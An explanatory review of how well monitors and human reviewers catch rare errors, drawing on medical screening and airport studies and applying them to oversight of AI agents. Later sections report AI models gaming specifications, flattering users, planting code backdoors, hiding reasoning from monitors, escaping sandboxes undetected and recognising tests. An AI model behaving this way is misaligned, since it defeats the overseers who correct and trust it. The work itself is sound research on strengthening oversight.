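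Hospitals have a duty to prevent "never events", but these errors do happen, and they usually lead to a full investigation aimed at preventing a repeat. A company could respond to a classifier's worst misses the same way if it learned of them. Hospitals often discover a severe allergic reaction because the patient becomes visibly ill, but a leaked name can sit in a database unnoticed for years.

### Dangers that a rule can exclude

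A software rule can prevent an error entirely if the software has the facts it needs and the error's definition leaves nothing to judgment. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes a system that will not write directions for taking a medicine if an essential part is missing or has conflicting values. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites an experiment in which six language models made 1.2 million tool calls in health records and often failed to notice mismatched patient identities. An ordinary program that compared two patient numbers would catch every mismatch between them.

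*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 review, suggests that in the near term, language models may be more practical for narrow tasks with checkable answers than for fully autonomous drug safety work. Hard guardrails are also easiest to apply to such tasks.

Some designs prevent an error instead of checking for it afterwards. If software copied each drug name from a structured field and the language model could not write drug names itself, the model could not invent one. The name could still be wrong if someone had filled in the field incorrectly.

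Even a precise definition can be hard for a classifier to apply. A rule may define surgery on the wrong body part exactly, but a program reading a nurse's account still has to work out which knee the surgeon was supposed to operate on. *PSEBench* (2026) breaks Minnesota's 29 reportable adverse health events into explicit decision clauses and uses them to generate 5,074 test cases, some with missing or uncertain information. Its tests of 15 language models found gaps that developers would have to close before the models could sort such events reliably.

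The table compares errors in medicine with similar problems for AI agents.

| Error | Possible rule | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A translation contains an invented drug name | Each listed drug in one text must match a drug in the other | Some misspellings, and correct names in the wrong roles |
| A pharmacy's directions are incomplete | Each essential part must have exactly one value | Complete directions with the wrong dose |
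| A program opens the wrong patient's record | The patient numbers must match | A wrong number entered at the start |
| A translation reverses what happened when a patient restarted a drug | None that is reliable | Not applicable |
| An agent deletes a company's files | The agent's account cannot delete files | Damage through actions the account allows |
| An agent hides a security hole in a program | None that is reliable | Not applicable |

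Hakim and colleagues also count misreading what happened when a patient stopped or restarted a drug as a never event, but their guardrails do not address it. Experts found such errors in 13 of the 210 translations (6%). If a translation changes "the rash came back" to "the rash did not come back", every drug and adverse event still matches the Japanese report. Only a person or another language model that understands both sentences can notice the difference.

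If a guardrail blocks the usual command for deleting files, an agent can write a short program that does the same thing. Removing the account's permission to delete files blocks both methods, although the agent might still find a password for another account. Permissions can therefore stop some harmful actions without a monitor having to recognise them, but the developer still needs a monitor to catch an agent hiding a security hole in a program it has permission to edit.

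## Experiments and trials with human reviewers

Most monitors pass their flags to a person. If that person dismisses a true alert, the harm goes ahead just as if the monitor had missed it, so an organisation needs to know the recall of the monitor and its reviewers together:

end-to-end recall = monitor's recall × share of true alerts that reviewers act on

If a monitor has 95% recall and reviewers act on 70% of its true alerts, together they catch about 67% of target events. Raising the monitor's recall to 99% would increase that share to only 69%, and a perfect monitor would increase it to 70%. If recall stayed at 95% but reviewers acted on 80% of true alerts, the share would rise to 76%. If one in ten correct decisions came too late to prevent the harm, the share caught in time would fall from the original 67% to 60%.

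Tests of human reviewers need to match the conditions of their daily work. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test in which half the alerts are real will probably overstate the share of real alerts that reviewers catch on the job.

### The low-prevalence effect

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

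For someone who reviews alerts, prevalence is the share of alerts that are real, which is the monitor's precision. If the picture-search figures held for alerts, a monitor with 90% recall and 50% precision would, together with its reviewer, catch 84% of dangerous events. A monitor with 99% recall and 1% precision would lead to only 69% being caught, because the reviewer would miss more of the real alerts. The exact figures won't carry over from pictures to alerts, but a developer who lowers a monitor's threshold to catch more events could end up catching fewer.

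In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction | False alarms, no correction | Tools missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
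| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

False alarms fell as misses rose, which is what happens when a monitor's threshold goes up. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell targets from other items (d′) from the amount of evidence the person demands before reporting one (the criterion, c):

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −[z(recall) + z(false positive rate)] / 2

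Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the people who could not correct themselves, the average rates in the table give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. They could tell when a tool was present equally well at each prevalence, but they needed more evidence before reporting one as tools became rarer.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. Rarity produced a large shift in criterion and no reliable change in ability, and professional searchers were not reliably less affected than novices. The average shift may be overestimated, since small studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the experiments also set low prevalence at 2% to 5%, far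 higher than in the million-item stream, where about one alert in 1,100 is real.

A baggage search in the style of a phone game gives some idea of how well people spot very rare targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees stolen passwords could therefore stay alert to those and still overlook a kind of attack that turns up once a year.

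### Why people miss rare targets

Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of the misses happened because people got used to pressing the "nothing there" key and pressed it before they could stop themselves. When people could take back an answer, they nearly always did so to correct a miss, and at 2% prevalence this reduced the miss rate from 27% to 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct themselves. They based this strong conclusion on ten people, whose miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer.

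Rich and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do We Miss Rare Targets?*, found that the cause of misses depends on the type of search. When the target stood out at a glance, misses were mostly response errors, and a forced delay before answering removed the effect of rarity. When people had to inspect items one by one, they missed targets because they stopped looking too soon, and a delay did not help. Reading an agent's transcript is much more like the second task. An "undo" button in a review tool, though easy to add, won't help someone who stopped reading before the dangerous command.

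Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. The same is probably true of alert review, which is slow and repetitive.

It was unclear whether any of this applied to experts who take their time. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and a large radiology experiment published in 2003 had found no significant effect of prevalence. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in a working clinic in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload, slowly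 enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%.

The later session also differed in that the radiologists knew they were taking a test and no patient was waiting for the result. But an organisation that tests its alert reviewers in a special session changes all of these conditions too, so the comparison is a fair warning about what such a test would fail to show.

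The effect may be smaller among people who review alerts about agents, because they seldom learn whether they were right to close an alert. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts more when people learn after every item whether they were right, perhaps because they are repeatedly told that nothing was there. They suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback overstate the effect for workplaces with little feedback.

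### Attempts to reduce the misses

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slowing responses, searching in pairs and mixing in more common targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also increased false alarms.

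Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other methods that failed to reduce the effect: showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at, filming them as they worked, and splitting each picture into two halves. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

Experimenters did eliminate the effect by asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. This instruction is useless at an airport, because people pick something from every bag. The effect came back when other experimenters added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target. A monitor and a human reviewer divide the work in much the same way, with the monitor picking the suspicious item and the reviewer deciding whether it is dangerous. Having a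 monitor pick out items may therefore not be enough to eliminate the effect in reviewers.

Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary displays without a measurable rise in false alarms. In another experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os. Eye tracking suggested that planting leads people to look first at items resembling the planted target rather than to search more thoroughly.

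A company that plants examples of stolen passwords in its review queue should therefore expect reviewers to get better at noticing stolen passwords, but they may well get no better at noticing a hidden security hole. The staff time spent on planting could also be used in other ways. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

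### Planted images at airports

Many airports routinely test screeners with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. Airports use the system to keep screeners alert and measure their performance, and European Union rules require extra training for those who score too low.

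For a long time, it was unclear whether screeners' scores on planted images reflected how well they catch real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests.

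A score needs many planted images before it can tell one screener from another. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability r₁ changes when a test becomes k times as long:

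r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

By this formula, a score needs about 390 images to reach a reliability of 0.9, which is desirable when the score affects someone's job. If images appear in 2.9% of bags, a screener would see that many in roughly 13,000 bags.

Planted images can also be too easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible fault, such as a knife that passed through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected onto bags. The average hit rate at the airport was 88%, but screeners may have scored some of those hits by spotting the fault rather than the weapon.

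This method should transfer well to AI agents. A developer can plant transcripts of known misbehaviour among the alerts and count how many the reviewers act on, which directly measures the second factor in end-to-end recall. If reviewers act on 700 of 1,000 planted alerts, the measured rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. That rate would be too high if the planted transcripts were cruder than real misbehaviour, or if reviewers learned to recognise them by a strange file name or date.

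### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that the experimenters had written but attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

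| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The experiment involved no patients, and that group had only five radiologists, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in practice. The result is still a concern for anyone who attaches a monitor's verdict to a transcript. If the monitor adds "probably a harmless workaround" to an alert, reviewers may accept that explanation, and an agent that misled the monitor would then mislead them too. A developer can reduce the risk by hiding the monitor's opinion until the reviewer has recorded their own, though the reviewer then loses the time that a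 good explanation would save.

Drug safety has also had the opposite problem, with reviewers distrusting software. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety reviewers at the FDA accepted a program that finds duplicate reports, because duplicates took up their time and a person can easily check a suggested pair. They distrusted software that judged whether a drug had caused an event, because it gave too little explanation for its results and reviewers could not add what they knew from outside the report. Experts also find that judgment hard. When three of them sorted reports into two groups by how likely the drug was to be the cause, all three agreed on only 61% of the reports.

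Some alerts about AI agents are likewise easy to check, and others are hard. A reviewer can confirm within a minute that an agent used a password it had no permission to use. If the alert is about a possible subtle security hole, the reviewer may need hours to check it, and is more likely to rely on general trust or distrust of the monitor.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Unlike these experiments, the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows whether people with AI support catch more or less in ordinary work over several years, because it followed women long enough for missed cancers to appear.

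In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years if no further round is due.

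*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds the number of interval cancers in each group.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
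| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the researchers' preset criterion for accepting the new arrangement, which was to rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, since a difference of 11 could easily be chance (p = 0.41). But radiologists did 44% less reading, so the trial is good evidence that using AI saved much work without a large loss of safety.

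The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Calculating back from the reported figures, it appears that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other. That is 76 more, yet only 11 fewer cancers surfaced afterwards. Since the two groups should have started with roughly equal numbers of cancers, many of the extra ones found with AI would probably have surfaced after the two years, or never. Sensitivity measured this way can rise because screening finds more slow-growing cancers, as well as because it misses fewer dangerous ones. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, so the extra cancers were not simply the mildest kind.

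An interval cancer isn't always a reader's mistake either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw possible signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. Better reading could therefore have caught at most about a third of these cancers, unless software can detect signs that people cannot see.

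Following patients after screening can also correct a misleading test result. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares two versions of a program on Norwegian data. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. A test using only the cancers found at screening would have made the update look like a clear improvement, even though it made almost no difference for interval cancers. A developer who tests a monitor for AI agents only on known incidents could similarly overestimate how much each update helps it catch incidents that people miss.

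### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Epic, whose medical records software runs in many US hospitals, supplied an alert meant to predict sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They could measure recall because sepsis shows up in a patient's records whether or not the alert goes off.

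Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The alert flagged 18% of all stays but had a recall of only 33% and a precision of 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Even the 33% overstates how much the alert could help, because doctors were already treating the patient in many of the stays it flagged. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Acting on every alert could at most have led to earlier treatment for those 183. Tests of monitors for AI agents should also check whether the agent's user had already noticed the damage, because an alert adds little in those cases.

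These figures describe an old version of Epic's sepsis model. In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had reworked the model, changing its definition of when sepsis begins and making it rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Still, hospitals had used the alert on thousands of patients before outsiders published a test of its recall, even though the records needed for such a test were already in the hospitals' own systems.

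### People who review AI agents

The closest direct evidence on AI agents comes from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage*, in which human auditors had a recall of 55%. More than half of the assignments they judged were sabotaged, so rarity does little to explain their misses. If a monitor caught 95% of sabotage and reviewers with the same recall as these auditors checked its alerts, the whole system would catch 52%. However, the auditors judged whole assignments, not alerts that pointed to a suspicious step. The task could be much easier with a good alert, or harder with a misleading one.

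Reviewers of text can reject what a good monitor correctly flags, as reviewers in Redgrave's legal study did with relevant documents. Legal documents are a better guide to agent transcripts than X-rays are, because reviewers of both have to read and interpret text instead of looking for a shape. However, the people who wrote the legal documents were not trying to deceive the software.

A trial like MASAI could settle more of this. A developer would randomly assign agents' sessions to two review arrangements and count the harm that surfaced later in each group. MASAI recorded about 775 cancers, including those found at screening. If one session in 100,000 were dangerous, a trial would need about 78 million sessions to include as many dangerous ones, which is a huge number but possible for a large company.

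The greater difficulty is that missed sabotage may never come to light. Most dangerous cancers eventually cause symptoms, and a deleted database causes complaints within hours, but a hidden security hole can stay in a program for years without visible harm until somebody uses it. A low count of later incidents of this kind could mean either that reviewers miss very little or that nobody has used the holes they missed.

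## Controlled tests of AI models that watch other AI models

In a controlled test, researchers create the misbehaviour themselves, so they know what a monitor should have flagged and can count its misses, including those that would go unnoticed in ordinary use. The hard part is making test cases that resemble what a real agent would do.

### Paired cases in AutoMonitor-Bench

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases. Each case contains a task and a model's answer, sometimes with its reasoning. Half the answers contain misbehaviour, and each of those is paired with a harmless answer to the same task, so a monitor gains nothing by flagging every task on a suspicious subject.

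Safety and permission violations make up 1,172 of the cases, including the harmless counterparts. Some are replies to harmful requests, taken from an existing collection in which people had marked the better of two replies. Others are pairs of programs for the same task, one secure and one with a security flaw.

Another 962 cases concern sycophancy and bias. The researchers took maths, science and moral questions with known answers and added a hint, such as a user's claim to be certain that the answer is D. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted wrong answer with it, which excluded questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

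The other 876 cases concern specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. For example, a programmer might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Yang and colleagues tried to provoke this by adding temptations to ordinary tasks, such as a bonus for finishing today. Two reviewers had to agree that an answer was gaming and not incompetence.

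Yang and colleagues chose cases that reviewers could verify over cases that occur naturally. They kept a task only if it had a clear pair of good and bad answers, so the set probably contains too few borderline cases, which are likely to be the hardest to catch. But the harmless answers may be harder than usual to clear, because many respond to a harmful or tempting request. In the safety category, a reply counts as "harmless" only because people preferred it to one other reply, so some apparent false alarms may be justified.

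### Misses and false alarms by monitor

Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Commercial models generally balanced the two kinds of error better than models with downloadable weights. Yang and colleagues mostly chose models that cost less than $10 per million tokens of output, because a monitor has to read so much. Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the patterns in the results are more useful than the exact rates.

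The table shows four monitors that had to answer only whether an answer contained misbehaviour.

| Monitor | Safety: missed | Sycophancy: missed | Gaming: missed | Safety: false alarms | Sycophancy: false alarms | Gaming: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 29% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 47% | 21% | 65% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 40% | 18% | 55% |
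| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 52% | 14% | 47% |

DeepSeek-V3 missed almost none of the safety violations but missed a third of the sycophancy, so an average would be a poor guide to either. Three of the four monitors did worst on sycophancy. Yang and colleagues suggest that a hint's influence is often spread through the reasoning, with no single sentence that reveals it. A leaked password or a harmful instruction is much easier to identify.

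The false alarm rates are far too high for a busy stream. Gemini-2.5-Flash caught 85% of the misbehaviour overall and flagged 36% of the harmless answers. At those rates, it would raise about 360,000 false alarms on a stream of a million items a day. It was only 2.4 times as likely to flag misbehaviour as to flag a harmless answer. If ten items in a million were dangerous, this likelihood ratio would have to be about 100,000 for half the alerts to be real. Ordinary traffic would be easier to clear than these answers, but the benchmark doesn't show how much easier.

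### What prompting and training changed

Yang and colleagues tried two other prompts. One required the monitor to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported, and the other showed it a few labelled examples first. Each cell below gives the overall miss rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Monitor | Yes or no only | With quoted evidence | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
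| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

They conclude that prompting mainly trades misses against false alarms, much as moving a threshold does. That fits three of the four monitors, but asking the fourth, Qwen3-14B, for evidence reduced both kinds of error. Prompts are easy to change, so a developer may as well try several on its own monitor, as long as it measures the rates of misses and false alarms each time.

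Letting the monitor reason before it answers also seems to help. The version of the small model Qwen3-4B that reasons first missed much less misbehaviour than the version that answers directly.

Training had larger effects. Yang and colleagues assembled 153,581 training examples of misbehaviour that is fairly easy to produce, then tested whether a small model trained on them would also recognise subtler kinds. Training the directly answering Qwen3-4B on insecure code cut its misses on such code from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of only 3%. But the same model then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on the whole collection raised the miss rate on gaming from 49% to 70%. Training on sycophancy questions lowered misses almost everywhere, but the monitor then flagged 64% to 93% of harmless answers.

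The rise in missed gaming may mostly reflect a change of threshold rather than a loss of ability. Yang and colleagues repeated the training on insecure code with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Its misses on gamed code rose from 43% to 90%, while its false alarms on honest code fell from 47% to 1%. These rates imply that its d′, a measure of how well a reviewer separates targets from other items, rose from about 0.25 to about 1. The model had become better at telling gamed code from honest code, but it flagged much less of both. The d′ of 1 is rough, because the 1% rate amounts to four false alarms at most. If a monitor gave scores instead of verdicts, a lower threshold might catch many of the cases it missed. Whatever the cause of the misses, a developer who trains a monitor on past incidents should test it on kinds of misbehaviour that the training left out.

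### When the watched model is stronger

AutoMonitor-Bench compares monitors on a fixed set of answers, so it cannot show how a monitor fares as the watched model improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having language models play games against each other. A player called the Houdini tries to defeat oversight, and a player called the Guard tries to prevent that. Every model got one rating as a Houdini and another as a Guard, using the Elo system from chess:

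chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

H is the Houdini's rating and G is the Guard's. The Guard wins half the games when the ratings are equal and about 9% when its rating is 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability separately from skill at each game, using models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They plotted each model's game rating against this score. They expected a flat stretch for models too weak to play, then a rising line, then another flat stretch where extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. The slope of the rising line shows how much a player's game rating improves as its general ability increases.

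| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find one hidden killer | Both sides improve, the Guard faster |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after hearing two models argue | The Guard improves, the Houdini does not |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer checks a program for hidden malicious behaviour | Both sides improve, the Houdini faster |
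| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | The Guard improves, the Houdini does not |

Backdoor Code is the game most like monitoring a coding agent, and in it greater ability helped the Houdini more than it helped the Guard. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but they were no better at hiding one. A Guard also wins when the Houdini's program fails its tests, so the Guard's win rate is higher than its recall on working backdoors. Even the strongest Houdinis beat the weakest Guards barely more than half the time. However, the programs were short, and Engels and colleagues say that people would often have found the backdoors obvious.

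They then asked whether a weak model could oversee a much stronger one through intermediate steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of the next, and so on. Every check has to succeed:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If the Houdini is 400 points more capable, the advantage disappears and a single check succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, each check spans 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so both checks succeed 58% of the time. With two models in between, all three checks succeed only 56% of the time, because the third check adds another chance to fail. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, adding models in between does not help.

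Engels and colleagues applied this to their fitted ratings to estimate the chance of success across a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game. The estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate. Even the Debate figure is not encouraging, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

These percentages are poor forecasts. The models dated from around the time of GPT-4o and misbehaved because a prompt told them to. The calculation also assumes that one failed check does not make the next more likely to fail, which is optimistic because a model that wrongly passed a check would then check its successor. The more lasting result is that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task. Developers who know that a monitor is 400 points weaker than its agent still have to find out how much that gap matters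 for the misbehaviour they are worried about.

To narrow the gap, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests using a smaller agent and letting it reason for longer, besides giving the monitor more computing time. The smaller agent can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its longer written reasoning is easier to monitor, though this uses more computing power overall. Monitoring also improved when the researchers asked the agent follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies.

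Even when a monitor raises an alert, the model it warns may be too weak to use it. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), models negotiated the sale of a used car with a failing transmission. The seller knew about the fault and had been told to hide it. A monitor with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) read the private reasoning of sellers, some of which had 235 billion or more, and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. Warned buyers walked away more often, but the weaker ones often accepted a bad deal because they could not turn the warning into a sensible counter-offer. The researchers checked the monitor by reading 60 of its alerts, which measures precision (the share of alerts that were correct) but not how often the monitor missed concealment.

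### Whether different models miss the same cases

The formulas for combined monitors showed that a second monitor helps much less if it misses the same events as the first. For language models that watch other models, the evidence on whether monitors miss the same events is still indirect. The AutoMonitor-Bench results by category provide partial evidence, because two monitors that are both weak in one category will miss more of the same cases than if their errors were independent.

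If errors are independent within each category, the miss rates in the first table imply that about 3.2% of the misbehaviour would get past both DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Multiplying their average miss rates gives only 2.2%. The difference comes mostly from sycophancy, where both are weak. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same calculation by category gives 4.5%, compared with 5.4% from multiplying the averages, because GPT-4o-mini does worst on the safety violations that Gemini-2.5-Flash nearly always catches. DeepSeek-V3 is still the better partner for Gemini-2.5-Flash, despite the greater overlap in what they miss, because it misses much less than GPT-4o-mini overall.

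Both calculations probably understate how often monitors miss the same cases, because some cases within a category are harder than others for every monitor. All 22 monitors judged the same cases, so anyone with their individual verdicts could measure the overlap directly by counting the cases each pair missed together. Developers who do this with their own monitors should count each kind of misbehaviour separately, because two monitors may catch each other's misses on one kind but miss the same cases on another.

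### Less for monitors to read

In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at AISI reported that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The findings come from AISI's tests of new models before release. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Seven months earlier, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight was likely to erode without intervention.

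One test measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the same student about six minutes. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads its chain of thought may reveal less about how it reached a decision. However, these times are only estimates of difficulty, and skill at maths may not carry over to planning misbehaviour.

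AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this more reliably than earlier ones, though they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test measured whether models can omit content when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do so without instruction.

A third test used a sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, and a monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unreleased model that AISI calls DERWENT did so in 32% of its attempts. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all of them. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with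 its safeguards switched off. Attempts can fail for reasons unrelated to the monitor, so the 45% is not the monitor's miss rate.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), researchers studied the same two abilities, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and so can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, can increase control over the reasoning, as can training on text written by other models. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they also expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Because developers ordinarily improve models in these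 ways, they may have to give up some capability to keep a model's reasoning readable.

凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. In the sandbox test, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This suggests that monitoring works better for well-secured systems, where an agent would have to do something elaborate, than for careless set-ups where one ordinary-looking command does the damage. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and expects that monitors may reliably catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour in future.

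### Agents that recognise a test

When software finds a duplicate drug safety report, the next duplicate does not become harder to match. Drug safety data do change over time, for instance when doctors start using the wording of a new warning, but the classifier does not cause these changes. An evaluator can therefore test the classifier on labelled reports that were held back and expect about the same recall next month if the mix of reports stays the same.

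A capable agent may act differently if it notices that it is being tested or monitored. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. In the used-car experiment, sellers changed their behaviour when they knew about the monitor but still concealed the fault.

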